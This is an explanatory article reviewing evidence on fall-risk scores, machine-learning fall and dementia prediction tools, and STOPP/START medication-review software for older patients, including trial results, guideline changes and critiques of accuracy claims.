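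Staff who gave up the score also received training in the new procedure, which may itself have reduced falls. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, a 2022 review led by Morris, found that educating patients and staff lowered the odds of falling by 38%, while scored tools had no significant effect. The physiotherapy evidence database PEDro rated the trial by Morris and colleagues 4 out of 10, partly because the groups were not comparable at the start and nobody was blinded. The trial, like the earlier one, was also too small to compare serious injuries, with three serious events in one group and four in the other.

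Despite these faults, two trials with different designs found no sign that the score was preventing falls. But both trials removed only the score, and staff still chose precautions, so the results don't support ignoring the risk of falls altogether.

### A score tied to a package of precautions

One possible defence of the score is that hospitals had never acted on it properly. The 6-PACK trial tested this on 24 acute wards in six Australian hospitals. On half of the wards, nurses updated a nine-item score every shift. Each high-risk patient was supposed to get a "falls alert" sign and at least one of five other precautions: supervision in the bathroom, a walking aid within reach, regular trips to the toilet, a very low bed, or an alarm on the bed or chair.

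Nurses on the wards with the programme used the score and precautions three times as often as nurses on the other wards. But over a year and 46,245 admissions, there were 7.46 falls per 1,000 bed days with the programme and 7.03 without it. The rate ratio was 1.04 (0.78 to 1.37) for falls and 0.96 (0.72 to 1.27) for injuries.

An earlier nine-year study of 271,095 patients at a single hospital had suggested that the same programme reduced injuries. The study had no randomised comparison group, and the trial did not confirm its result.

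Barker and colleagues conclude that the precautions probably don't work well enough. They also point out that the package included nothing specific for delirium, although earlier studies had found that about half of falls involve confused patients. If that explanation is right, a more accurate score would not have made the programme effective, because staff would only have applied the same weak precautions to better-chosen patients.

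Even so, hospitals can't assume that every precaution is safe to drop. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) reports a trial of reducing or eliminating the alarms that sound when a patient gets up. Reducing their use just met the trial's margin of 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, but eliminating them did not, because the data were consistent with as many as 3.68 extra falls. The trial also did not show that the alarms prevent falls.

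### The guideline of April 2025

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for health and social care in England. Its 2025 guideline *Falls* (NG249) states, "Do not use falls risk prediction tools". This instruction applies to everyone aged 65 or over, and to people aged 50 to 64 with a condition that makes falls more likely. NICE's previous advice against the tools, quoted in *Educating health professionals to optimise falls screening in hospitals*, covered only hospital inpatients. The new advice also covers people in care homes and people living at home.

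The committee behind the guideline relied partly on accuracy studies. NICE's *Evidence review C* (2024), a consultation draft, covers 34 studies of 15 tools, including walking tests and frailty scales. The committee wanted a sensitivity of about 70% and would accept a somewhat lower specificity. In hospitals, STRATIFY, a five-point score, did best, but the committee considered the evidence too weak to recommend it. The Morse scale met the standard among people living at home. One study of the scale in that group had only 125 participants, all stroke patients, and recorded 11 falls.

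The committee also doubted that anyone can predict a fall "with any accuracy", because a fall depends on the surroundings as well as the person. A patient who is steady by day may trip over a drip stand at night. The committee concluded from a study of German nursing homes that the frailest residents, those above level 7 on the Clinical Frailty Scale, were less likely to fall because they were less able to walk.

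A fixed standard of 70% is hard to defend, because the tolerable error depends on what staff do with the result. The committee had a better argument, which was that the scores sorted people into high and low risk but came with no recommendation about what to do next. It called them a possible "distraction". It wanted everyone in hospitals and care homes to have a full assessment, so no score was needed to choose who should get one.

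### What replaces the score

NICE recommends offering a comprehensive falls assessment to all the older people it covers in hospital or residential care. The assessment looks for causes that staff can treat, so it produces a list of problems rather than a number. Its 16 parts, used where appropriate, include blood pressure lying and standing, eyesight, footwear, continence, walking and balance. Staff also check for delirium and review the patient's medicines, a task for which separate software exists. They must act promptly on what they find. For instance, if a man's blood pressure drops when he stands up, a doctor might reduce his blood pressure tablets.

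For people living at home, staff begin by asking about falls in the past year. Someone who has fallen should get the full assessment if any of these also applies:

- the person is frail
- the fall caused an injury that needed treatment
- the person lost consciousness
- the person could not get up without help
- it was one of at least two falls that year

Others who have fallen get a test of walking and balance, and an exercise programme if it finds a problem. People who have not fallen get general advice on health and activity.

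NICE's approach still sorts people by risk, even though it produces no score. The evidence for it is also thin. The committee found only a few studies that supported past falls as a predictor, and none that established the most accurate way to assess someone. The main advantage of the approach is that each answer leads to a specific action.

The weakness of assessing everyone is the amount of work it takes. The committee noted that hospitals often lack the resources even to fill in risk tools, and a 16-part assessment takes far longer. A ward that can't assess everyone on the first day has to put some patients first. NICE partly allows for this, since the committee's explanation accepts risk tools used together with a full assessment. But patients who are assessed later can still fall while they wait, and in the 6-PACK trial falls were most common on the second day of a ward stay.

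### Whether machine learning changes the verdict

A machine learning model can use hundreds of facts from a patient's record, while a nurse's form uses a handful. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a fall-risk model at a hospital in Singapore. They trained it on patients from 2016 and tested it on adults admitted in 2022 and 2023. Its AUROC was 0.79, against 0.65 for the hospital's four-question nursing score. The model had lower sensitivity than the nursing score (46% against 58%) but higher specificity (86% against 72%).

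The test sample contained 163 patients who fell and 815 who did not. The researchers had chosen five patients without a fall for each one with a fall, so one patient in six had fallen. Of the 187 patients the model flagged, 76 had fallen, which gives a PPV of about 40%. Falls are much rarer on a real ward, so the PPV is lower there. The table applies the model's published sensitivity and specificity to several fall rates.

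| Patients | Share who fall | PPV | False alarms per faller found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore test sample | 16.7% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Amsterdam hospital, aged 70 or over | 2.2% | 7% | 14 |
| Round figure for comparison | 2.0% | 6% | 15 |
| Taiwanese hospital, adults | 0.4% | 1.3% | 76 |

The Amsterdam rate, 470 patients in 21,286, comes from a study in NICE's *Evidence review D* (2024), and the Taiwanese rate from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *The Fall Risk Screening Scale Is Suitable for Evaluating Adult Patient Fall*. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere. This probably overstates how well the model would perform in Amsterdam, where the patients were older and it would flag more of those who never fall.

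For Singapore, no assumption is necessary because Mordiffi and colleagues also report results for all 59,963 admissions. The model flagged 7,783 patients, of whom 76 fell, a PPV of 1%. The nurses' score flagged 16,395 patients, of whom 95 fell, a PPV of 0.6%. The model therefore flagged fewer than half as many patients, but they included 19 fewer of those who fell. The paper gives the model's accuracy in the test sample as 67%, but the published counts work out at 80%, and flagging nobody in that sample would have been 83% accurate.

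The model's sensitivity at its original threshold fell from 80% on the 2016 data to 46% by 2022. In between, the hospital had changed its record system, its diagnosis codes and the way it wrote the names of medicines. The AUROC barely moved, so the model could still rank patients about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new data.

Such models may also learn from the fall itself. A head injury code was one of the two strongest predictors in Singapore, and a coder may have added it because the patient fell on the ward. The risk is plainer in a Chinese model. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls*, used nursing records from the week before and the week after each fall. Their eight predictors included a fall in the past three months and the Morse score, which rises after a fall. Even so, the AUROC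 was only 0.744, in a sample where one patient in three had fallen. The model also needs a Morse score, so nurses would still have to fill one in.

A Japanese study, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of In-Hospital Falls in Adult Inpatients* (Nishino, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what machine learning can do at a realistic fall rate. It used the records of 83,917 patients aged 65 or over, of whom 2.6% fell within 30 days. The best of its four models had an AUROC of 0.787. The researchers tested it on patients from the same two hospitals, so this was not external validation.

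| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients who fell | Share who fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 9,045 | 79 | 0.9% |
| 2% to under 5% | 5,753 | 173 | 3.0% |
| 5% to under 10% | 1,727 | 143 | 8.3% |
| 10% or more | 259 | 40 | 15.4% |

The predicted risks matched the observed fall rates. But 85% of the patients in the highest-risk group did not fall, and that group contained only 40 of the 435 who did. More than half of those who fell had a predicted risk below 5%.

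If a ward flagged every patient with a predicted risk of at least 5%, about 9% of the flagged patients would fall, as would 1.7% of the others. By the net benefit rule, the model is useful only for precautions that become worth taking at a risk between those two figures. Putting the call bell within reach takes almost no effort, so every patient should have it. Having a nurse sit beside one patient all night probably takes too much staff time to justify at a 9% risk. The model might be well suited to a precaution between these two, such as an extra escorted trip to the toilet before dawn. About half of the falls that Nishino and colleagues examined in incident reports involved going to the toilet, and they peaked between four and six in the morning.

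Machine learning improves the ranking of patients by fall risk, but this doesn't resolve the objection based on the 6-PACK trial. A better ranking is useful only if there is a precaution that works but takes too much money or staff time to give to everyone, and someone still has to find one.

### The case for eFalls

This objection is weaker outside hospital, where exercise programmes do reduce falls and no service could assess every older person. Archer and colleagues published eFalls in 2024 for use in general practice. It calculates the chance that a patient aged 65 or over will go to hospital with a fall or fracture in the next year. It uses facts already in the practice's records, such as age, medicines, dizziness and earlier fractures, so it needs no form. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Using health records to predict patients’ risk of falling*, the team used more than 750,000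 records and hopes to see eFalls built into the record systems of UK practices.

The best argument for eFalls is that it could identify people before their first serious fall. NICE's questions identify people who have already fallen, and only if someone asks and they remember. In external validation on 81,685 people, eFalls had a c-statistic of 0.816. An American version of the electronic frailty index, which wasn't designed to predict falls, reached 0.791 for falls with injury. The gain from a dedicated tool may therefore be small, though the two studies covered different populations.

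At a cut-off of 25% predicted risk, eFalls had a sensitivity of 19% and a specificity of 97%. In a practice with 2,000 older patients, about 58 would go to hospital with a fall or fracture in a year. The tool would flag 69 people, including 11 of the 58, and miss the other 47. This PPV of 16% is reasonable for offering exercise classes, which do little harm to people who would not have fallen. However, before any adjustment to local data, eFalls predicted more than twice as many falls as occurred.

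The committee rejected eFalls because it overestimated risk, covered only falls that led to hospital and did not reach 70% on both sensitivity and specificity at any published cut-off. The last result depended as much on the choice of cut-offs as on the tool. A score with a c-statistic of 0.82 can usually reach about 74% on both measures if the cut-off is low enough. But it would then flag more than a quarter of older patients, and only about 8% of those flagged would have a serious fall.

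NG249 makes no exception for eFalls, so a practice that used it to predict falls would go against the guideline. However, NICE guidelines are not mandatory, and the committee called for more research on such models. The advice against prediction tools is also less clear than the one-line instruction suggests, because in *Evidence review D* the committee extended it to all settings but decided to make no recommendation about electronic records. The committee does not object to the electronic frailty index, since that is used to identify frailty, and a high score may then prompt a falls assessment. The newer eFI2 is closer to a falls prediction tool, because falls are part of the outcome it predicts.

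### Evidence that automated scores prevent falls

Mordiffi and colleagues state that they tested only prediction, and that measuring effects on patients or nurses' workload would require a prospective study. The Japanese and Chinese studies also used stored records.

The closest thing to a test of benefit in NICE's reviews is a pair of economic studies of walking tests that use body-worn sensors. One, based on a single randomised trial, found that a system named GaitSmart cost less than standard care and improved health. The other modelled a sensor test followed by group exercise and found that the combination cost less and worked better than no assessment and no exercise, so the exercise alone may account for the entire result. The committee considered neither study strong enough to support a recommendation.

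The health service has adopted fall-prediction software without waiting for such proof. In March 2025, seven weeks before NG249 appeared, *New AI fall prediction tool being rolled out across the NHS* (Alexander, 2025) reported that more than two-thirds of England's regional care systems were already using software from the home-care company Cera. The tool reportedly predicted the risk of falling with 97% accuracy. That figure means little, because a tool that flagged nobody would also have been 97% accurate in the population used to validate eFalls. NHS England hoped that Cera's software would prevent around 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day.

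A trial could test such hopes by having the software choose which patients get the precautions in one group and nurses choose them in the other, but it would have to be large. Barker and colleagues cite an estimate that prevention programmes cut the odds of falling in hospital by about a tenth, or one fall prevented every six weeks on a 30-bed ward. A trial would need to record about 2,800 falls to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a reduction of that size, and more after allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. The 6-PACK trial recorded 1,831 falls.

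## Flagging possible dementia from medical records

Ward staff usually notice a fall and write it down, but dementia can go unrecorded for years. In *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025) estimate that about half of people with dementia and 90% of people with mild cognitive impairment have no diagnosis. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves daily life largely intact. Two American teams have built software that searches routine medical records for undiagnosed patients, and both have tried it in primary care (general practice). Indiana University and the Regenstrief Institute developed the passive digital marker. The health system Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco, developed eRADAR.

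### What the software looks for

A 79-year-old woman's medical record might show a stroke, an antidepressant prescription, two emergency department visits last winter and a nurse's note that she mixed up her tablets. Each of these is somewhat more common in people with dementia, and software can combine many such facts into a probability that she has it. But depression, thyroid disease, vitamin B12 deficiency or the tablets themselves could produce the same record.

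To diagnose dementia, a clinician has to establish that a patient's thinking has declined enough to interfere with daily life, and then look for other causes. The memory clinic used in the Indiana trial does this with an interview with someone who knows the patient, a physical and neurological examination, tests of memory and thinking, a brain scan and blood tests. The software does none of this, so its flag is only a reason to examine the patient.

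Ben Miled, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting dementia*, trained the passive digital marker on diagnoses, prescriptions, the text of medical notes, age, sex and race. According to *Predicting the onset of Alzheimer’s disease and related dementia*, they used 2,159 patients with dementia and 11,558 without, and distinguished the two groups by diagnosis codes. The marker predicted dementia a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.77. The notes alone gave 0.74, compared with 0.70 for prescriptions alone and 0.65 for diagnoses alone.

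Diagnosis codes are a poor reference standard for a tool meant to find undiagnosed people. Some of the 11,558 comparison patients probably had dementia that nobody had recorded, and the software learned to treat them as healthy. This error may be more common for Black and Hispanic patients, since doctors miss mild cognitive impairment more often in these groups, as *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening* points out. Software trained on doctors' diagnoses also learns to predict whom doctors will diagnose, including patients they would have diagnosed without the software.

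The eRADAR team developed its tool on a better standard, research diagnoses. *Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition* describes their source, a long-running study at Kaiser Permanente Washington that regularly tests all its participants for cognitive impairment, whether or not their own doctors suspect it. *TESTING ERADAR* (Dublin, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84.

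Boustani, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, tested a newer version of the Indiana marker against a stricter standard, the consensus diagnosis that specialists reached after a full assessment. The AUROC was 0.77 one month ahead and 0.75 a year ahead, though the study had only 204 patients.

The trial publications don't report PPV at the thresholds used, so the last row of the table gives rough substitutes based on their results.

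| | Passive digital marker | eRADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Diagnoses, prescriptions, notes, age, sex, race | Dementia-related symptoms, risk factors, use of health care |
| Reference standard in development | Diagnosis codes | Research assessments |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Trial threshold | Predicted risk above 59% | Top 15% of scores (top 20% for Black patients in San Francisco) |
| Flagged patients with impairment | 24% received a diagnosis within a year | About half of those who came for an assessment |

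### The Indiana trial

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis. It included 5,325 patients aged 65 or over with no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to usual care, three to the marker alone, and three to the marker plus the Quick Dementia Rating System, a questionnaire of ten multiple-choice items that patients answered through an online portal in under three minutes.

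A positive result on either tool sent a message to the clinician's inbox listing the main reasons for the result. The final version of the message recommended referring the patient to the memory clinic. Clinicians made little use of the system at first, so the researchers repeated the training and changed the display.

| Within 12 months | Usual care | Marker alone | Marker and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
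| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Any follow-up test | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |

The marker alone had no detectable effect on diagnoses, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.11). With the questionnaire added, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than under usual care (5% to 64%). The share of patients diagnosed rose by about a quarter, although Boustani and colleagues also describe the result as a 31% increase in the rate of diagnosis.

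They had expected the combination to raise that share from 6% to 13%, but usual care alone reached 12.4%, which left much less room for improvement than planned. The estimates have also changed. *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials* (Boustani, 2025), a conference abstract about the same 5,325 patients, gave adjusted odds ratios of 1.44 for the combination and 1.06 for the marker alone. The final paper supersedes these figures, but the change suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis.

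In all three groups, patients the marker flagged were more likely to receive a diagnosis than those it did not flag, even in the usual-care clinics, where clinicians never saw the results. One would expect this of software trained on doctors' diagnoses, and it may explain why the marker added nothing by itself. Another likely reason is that clinicians often took no action. In the combined group, 58% of flagged patients who had not answered the questionnaire had no follow-up test on record, although the message recommended a referral for all of them.

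### Whether the questionnaire made the difference

It is tempting to credit the questionnaire, since adding it turned a null result into a positive one. But only 476 of the 2,301 patients in those clinics completed it. The paper reports results for the patients who did not, and subtracting them from the totals gives the first row of this table:

| Patients in the combined group | Number | Any follow-up test | New diagnosis |
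|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the questionnaire | 476 | 35.5% | 13.7% |
| No questionnaire, flagged by the marker | 663 | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| No questionnaire, not flagged | 1,162 | 34.4% | 11.3% |

Patients who answered the questionnaire were diagnosed slightly less often than those who did not (13.7% against 15.9%). They may have been healthier, because using an online portal takes some mental ability. Still, the extra diagnoses can't have come mainly from their answers.

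More surprisingly, 34.4% of the 1,162 patients in the last row had a follow-up test even though they triggered no message, compared with 29.0% of all patients under usual care. Something other than the alerts must have increased testing in these clinics. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made clinicians trust the marker more, which could explain extra tests in flagged patients but not in the others. The invitation may have prompted people to mention their memory to the doctor even if they never filled in the form, or the training may have made staff more alert to dementia.

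The three clinics may also have tested and diagnosed more people before the trial began. With three clinics in each group, chance could easily produce such a difference. Boustani and colleagues report that less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses lay between clinics. Because the clinics averaged about 590 patients each, even half a percent would make the trial only about as informative as one that randomised a quarter as many patients individually. Their analysis allowed for differences between clinics, but nine clinics are too few to estimate those differences well.

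No group received the questionnaire alone, so the trial can't show whether the marker contributed anything to the combination. A physician who rated the paper by Boustani and colleagues for a McMaster University service also asked whether patients who report symptoms might get a diagnosis without the algorithm. A second trial could help settle whether the effect is real. Decentrialz's *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Studies* listed it as still recruiting in October 2025, with a target of 3,150 participants. A fourth group given only the questionnaire would have made it more useful, but the protocol by Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues (2022), *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, sets out the same three groups for both trials.

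### The eRADAR outreach trial

In 11 clinics at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco, a member of the eRADAR research team directly invited high-scoring patients to a "brain health" visit, in person or by video or phone. The visit covered symptoms of depression and everyday tasks such as managing money, and included the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. The patient and the primary care doctor received the results, and the doctor decided whether to make a diagnosis.

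The trial randomised doctors, so high-scoring patients got either the invitation or usual care, depending on their doctor. It included 3,417 patients at Kaiser and 1,271 in San Francisco. Of those invited, 29% completed a visit at Kaiser and 31% in San Francisco. Among those who came, results suggested dementia in 17% at Kaiser and 21% in San Francisco, and mild cognitive impairment in 32% and 31% respectively.

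For every 1,000 patients invited at Kaiser, about 290 came. About 49 of them had possible dementia, 93 had possible mild impairment and 148 had neither. The other 710 were not assessed. People worried about their memory may have been more willing to come, or people with dementia may have been less able to arrange it, so the results can't be applied to those who stayed away. As with delirium at Mount Sinai, a high detection rate partly reflects who was examined.

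Completion rates were 52% to 74% lower for older patients than for younger ones, and for Black and Asian patients than for white ones. The gap was in the same range for Spanish speakers in San Francisco, although visits there were available in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese. The San Francisco team had flagged the top 20% of Black patients instead of the top 15% so that the software would find an equal share of their dementia cases. Flagging a third more Black patients doesn't make up for a completion rate less than half that of white patients.

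The main outcome is the rate of dementia diagnosis over 12 months. Dublin and colleagues expected follow-up to end by April 2025. The preliminary results from Barnes and colleagues don't compare diagnoses with those under usual care, so they can't show whether the outreach worked.

Everyone in both groups had a high eRADAR score, so even a clear increase would be evidence for the visit and not for the software. To test the software, the researchers would have to offer the same number of visits to patients chosen in some simpler way, such as by age, and see which method found more dementia. The marker-only group in the Indiana trial did isolate the effect of the software, and that was the group with no benefit.

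### Whether more diagnoses mean success

Researchers can count diagnoses from medical records at almost no cost. But the Indiana trial's main results combine codes for dementia and mild cognitive impairment. Many people with mild impairment never develop dementia, so it matters a great deal which diagnosis increased.

The trial also did not check whether the additional diagnoses were right. A clinician who has just read that a patient is at high risk may record impairment on weaker evidence than usual, and the trial would then count the effect of automation bias as success. As Boustani and colleagues acknowledge, the measure of follow-up testing counted each thyroid or vitamin B12 test as a dementia assessment, although doctors order these tests for many reasons.

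Patients may not know about a correct diagnosis in their medical records. Minhas (2026), in *Dementia diagnosis underreporting is common and associated with reduced care engagement*, summarises a study of older Americans who probably had dementia and had a diagnosis in their insurance claims. They failed to report that diagnosis far more often than other chronic conditions. Some may have forgotten it, and others may never have heard it from a doctor. Those who didn't report it did less planning and had less contact with care afterwards. This is only an association, but a diagnosis code can hardly help patients and families plan if they don't know about it.

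Better outcome measures would include whether patients had named someone to make decisions for them, whether family carers had received support, and whether emergency admissions fell. Neither trial has published such results. Trials of medication-review software show that doctors can change what they do without any gain in patients' health.

### Early diagnosis and false flags

Early diagnosis has advantages for people who do have dementia. They can settle their finances and say what care they would want while they can still decide. Their families can get help before a crisis, and Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, has adopted a programme of comprehensive dementia care. Drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, are now available for early Alzheimer's disease, though they can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain and don't treat other dementias.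 Boustani and colleagues cite an estimate that lifestyle changes can cut the risk of dementia by up to 45%, but that supports prevention for everyone and doesn't require flagging anyone.

Patients' wishes are mixed. In a survey cited in *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening*, 79% of Americans said they would want a diagnosis while their symptoms were still minor. Yet Kleiman and colleagues report that up to 38% of primary care patients refuse a cognitive test, and about 70% of the patients the eRADAR team invited never completed a visit. The survey asked about a diagnosis, which is more appealing than a flag that is usually wrong.

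An average clinic in the combined Indiana group had 767 eligible patients. At the 36% rate seen in patients without a questionnaire, the marker would flag about 280 of them. Around 67 of those flagged would receive a diagnosis within a year, and more than 200 would not. Some of those 200 would have impairment that doctors had missed, so the true share of false alarms is probably lower than these figures suggest. Boustani told the Regenstrief Institute that the approach needs "zero clinician time or money". This may be true of collecting the data, but someone would still have to talk to the 280 flagged patients.

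If the recommendation were followed, the patients without impairment would have an unnecessary memory assessment and brain scan, and they and their families might spend weeks in fear. Relatives might also treat them differently because of the stigma of dementia. If "possible dementia" stays in the record, hospital staff might later attribute sudden confusion to dementia and miss delirium. A mistaken flag can also help a patient if the assessment uncovers depression or vitamin B12 deficiency.

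Evidence on distress is reassuring but limited. Nicole Fowler of the Regenstrief Institute, who also worked on the Indiana marker trial, says that 15 years of research have found no harm from early detection "as measured by patient distress". In CHOICE, an earlier Indiana trial of brief memory tests, screening did not worsen depression, anxiety or quality of life. But screening also barely changed how many people received a diagnosis (3.4% with screening and 3.1% without), so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of an additional diagnosis, right or wrong. Surveys after the eRADAR visits found high satisfaction, but they covered only people who had agreed to come.

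Under the net benefit rule, the marker is worth using only for an action whose risk threshold lies between 11%, the diagnosis rate among unflagged patients, and 24%, the rate among flagged ones. Both rates are probably too low because doctors miss cases. Asking patients about their memory takes so little effort that doctors should ask everyone. The threshold for a short cognitive test may well fall within the range. A full assessment with a brain scan probably needs a higher risk than the flag alone can establish, so the short test should come first. A low score shouldn't reassure anyone, because 131 of the 290 diagnoses among patients without a questionnaire were in people the marker had not flagged.

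In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American doctors on prevention, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening older adults for cognitive impairment. Boustani and colleagues still cited this as its latest position in November 2025. The statement covers people without recognised symptoms, so it doesn't apply to patients who complain of memory loss. In a trial in the Bronx, testing such patients led to far more follow-up care. Patients flagged by software fall between these groups, because their records contain entries that suggest possible dementia but they often haven't complained of memory loss. Medicare's annual wellness visit already includes a check for cognitive impairment.

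### Telling patients, and asking them first

In both trials the diagnosis remained the doctor's responsibility. The Indiana message went to the clinician, who would have to explain to the patient why a memory clinic wanted to see them. The trial report doesn't give the number of flagged patients who had that conversation. In the eRADAR trial the researchers made the first contact, which spared doctors the task, but a patient could first hear about possible dementia from a stranger. Veeva lists a study that tests sending messages to patients flagged by the Indiana marker. An automated message is a poor way to raise the possibility of dementia unless a clinician who knows the patient is ready to answer their questions.

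The university's ethics board waived consent for the use of patient records in the Indiana trial, so the software scored eligible patients in all nine clinics without their agreement. It therefore flagged some patients in the usual-care clinics without their or their doctors' knowledge. Withholding the flags was defensible while nobody knew whether they helped, and the marker-only result suggests that these patients lost little.

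A waiver of consent makes a trial like this practical, and asking for consent might have left out the people whom doctors overlook. The waiver is harder to justify in routine use, because people who would refuse a memory test may be scored without knowing it, and for a condition that many especially fear. The eRADAR team held five focus groups with patients and caregivers in 2018. Their advice is useful for designing a programme, but it doesn't replace asking the people who will be scored. Patients could decline the eRADAR visit, but the software had already scored them by then.

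When patients register, a clinic could tell them that software checks records for signs of dementia, and let them opt out. That would be harder to arrange outside the clinic. Barnes and other researchers have adapted the eRADAR method to Medicare claims, which would let someone score people without involving their doctors.

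## Medication-review software for older patients

A doctor who assesses an older person for memory loss or a fall also checks their medicines, since sleeping tablets alone can cause both. This takes a long time when the patient is on ten drugs. Software can do part of the work by comparing the prescriptions with a published set of rules and producing a list of advice. As with a score, the question is whether acting on that advice helps the patient.

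### Many medicines and the STOPP/START criteria

Polypharmacy usually means taking five or more drugs regularly. Most treatment guidelines cover one disease at a time, so a patient with heart failure, diabetes and arthritis can end up with three sets of drugs that each make sense alone but together cause dizziness or bleeding. A long list may still be appropriate, and many older patients also lack a drug that would help them. Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*, cite estimates that up to 30% of older people's hospital admissions are drug-related and that half of those are potentially preventable.

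The STOPP/START criteria are a list of common prescribing errors that experts have agreed on. STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions) covers drugs to avoid, and START (Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment) covers drugs that doctors often wrongly omit. Version 2, which the large trials used, has 80 STOPP and 34 START criteria. The STOPP criteria include taking benzodiazepines for four weeks or more and, most broadly, taking any drug without an evidence-based reason. The START criteria include a laxative for anyone who takes opioids regularly. *Assessing Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Seniors* cites a review of 62 studies in which 52% of hospital patients aged 65 or over, and 43% of people that age living at home, had at least one prescription that met a STOPP criterion.

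### From a drug list to advice

Checking the 114 STOPP/START criteria by hand is slow. *Frequency and Acceptance of Clinical Decision Support System-Generated STOPP/START Signals* (Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues, 2021) describes software that automates the check. Staff ask the patient which drugs they actually take, then enter these as standard codes, along with diagnoses, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results. The software tests the codes against 110 rules and raises a signal whenever a rule matches.

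The table shows what this could produce for an invented patient, a woman of 82 who is in hospital after a fall.

| In her record | Signals from the software | What a clinician might know |
|---|---|---|
| Temazepam (a benzodiazepine) for two years | Stop: taken for over four weeks. Stop: she has fallen | Stopping suddenly could cause withdrawal, so the dose must come down slowly |
| Omeprazole, with no diagnosis to explain it | Stop: no reason for it | An old letter mentions a bleeding ulcer |
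| Regular oxycodone (an opioid), no laxative | Stop the oxycodone. Start a laxative | She needs the oxycodone for now |
| Heart failure, no ACE inhibitor | Start an ACE inhibitor | She tried one last year and her blood pressure fell too low |

The software raises six signals, which was also the median in the study by Sallevelt and colleagues. Only two or three would be useful here, and two contradict each other.

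Some criteria are also hard to turn into code. The criterion that recommends statins excludes people at the end of life, but the software left this exception out. Where the wording was ambiguous, the developers chose to flag too much rather than too little. As a result, 819 of the 826 patients had at least one signal, so the software was no help in deciding which patients needed a review.

A trained doctor and pharmacist then judged whether each signal made sense for the patient. They accepted 39% of the 5,080 signals. If their judgement is the reference standard, that figure is the software's PPV. It varied enormously between rules:

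| Signal | Times raised | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Start vitamin D (housebound, falls or low bone density) | 99 | 76% |
| Stop a benzodiazepine after four weeks | 181 | 64% |
| Stop a drug with no evidence-based reason | 1,412 | 54% |
| Stop a second drug of the same class | 503 | 26% |
| Stop a blood-thinning drug because of bleeding risk | 75 | 4% |
| Start a strong opioid for moderate or severe pain | 162 | 3% |

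Switching off the last two rules would raise overall acceptance only from 39% to 41%, because poor signals came from many rules. The reference standard also varied between sites. After adjustment for differences between patients and wards, acceptance of STOPP signals was 27 percentage points higher in Ireland, where the criteria originated, than in Switzerland. Sallevelt and colleagues suspect that frequent staff changes at the Swiss site explain more of this gap than Irish familiarity with the criteria.

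### SENATOR: a report in the patient's record

The SENATOR trial tested software that sends its advice straight to the doctor. Between July 2016 and February 2018 it enrolled 1,537 patients at teaching hospitals in Cork, Reykjavik, Aberdeen, Ghent, Madrid and Ancona. They took an average of about nine drugs a day. *Diabetes mellitus increases risk of adverse drug reactions and death*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that all were 65 or over with at least three chronic conditions, and that none were on geriatric wards.

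Half the patients, chosen at random, got usual care. For the other half, the software applied STOPP/START, checked for harmful combinations of drugs and diseases, and suggested ways to prevent delirium without drugs. According to the protocol, *The effect of SENATOR*, the researchers put the software's report in the patient's medical record. Doctors received it once and could accept or reject any of it.

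The main outcome in the SENATOR trial was a probable or certain adverse drug reaction within 14 days, or by discharge if that came sooner. It occurred in 24.5% of patients with the software and 24.8% without it. Doctors carried out only about 15% of the software's advice. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes SENATOR as "essentially a negative trial".

The same doctors could treat patients in both groups and apply what they had learned from one group to the other, but so little of the advice was carried out that this can hardly have hidden a large benefit. The short follow-up is a more serious limitation, because half the patients went home within about six days, which left little time for stopping a drug to make a difference.

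Researchers noticed the low uptake during the trial and interviewed 14 prescribers and 10 trial staff for *Factors Affecting Prescriber Implementation of Computer-Generated Medication Recommendations in the SENATOR Trial*. Much of the advice seemed unimportant compared with a serious acute illness, and it often reached doctors at an inconvenient time on a busy ward. The SENATOR team also suspects that hospital doctors see long-term prescriptions as the family doctor's responsibility. A surgeon treating a broken hip may agree that a patient should stop taking sleeping tablets but leave someone else to arrange it.

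### OPERAM: a doctor and pharmacist deliver the advice

In the OPERAM trial, Blum and colleagues enrolled 2,008 patients aged 70 or over with at least three chronic conditions and five regular drugs, in Bern, Utrecht, Louvain and Cork. They randomised the attending doctors rather than the patients, to stop doctors from carrying advice from one group to the other. A doctor and a pharmacist filtered the software's signals before discussing the rest with the patient and the attending doctor, and then wrote to the family doctor. The whole process took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

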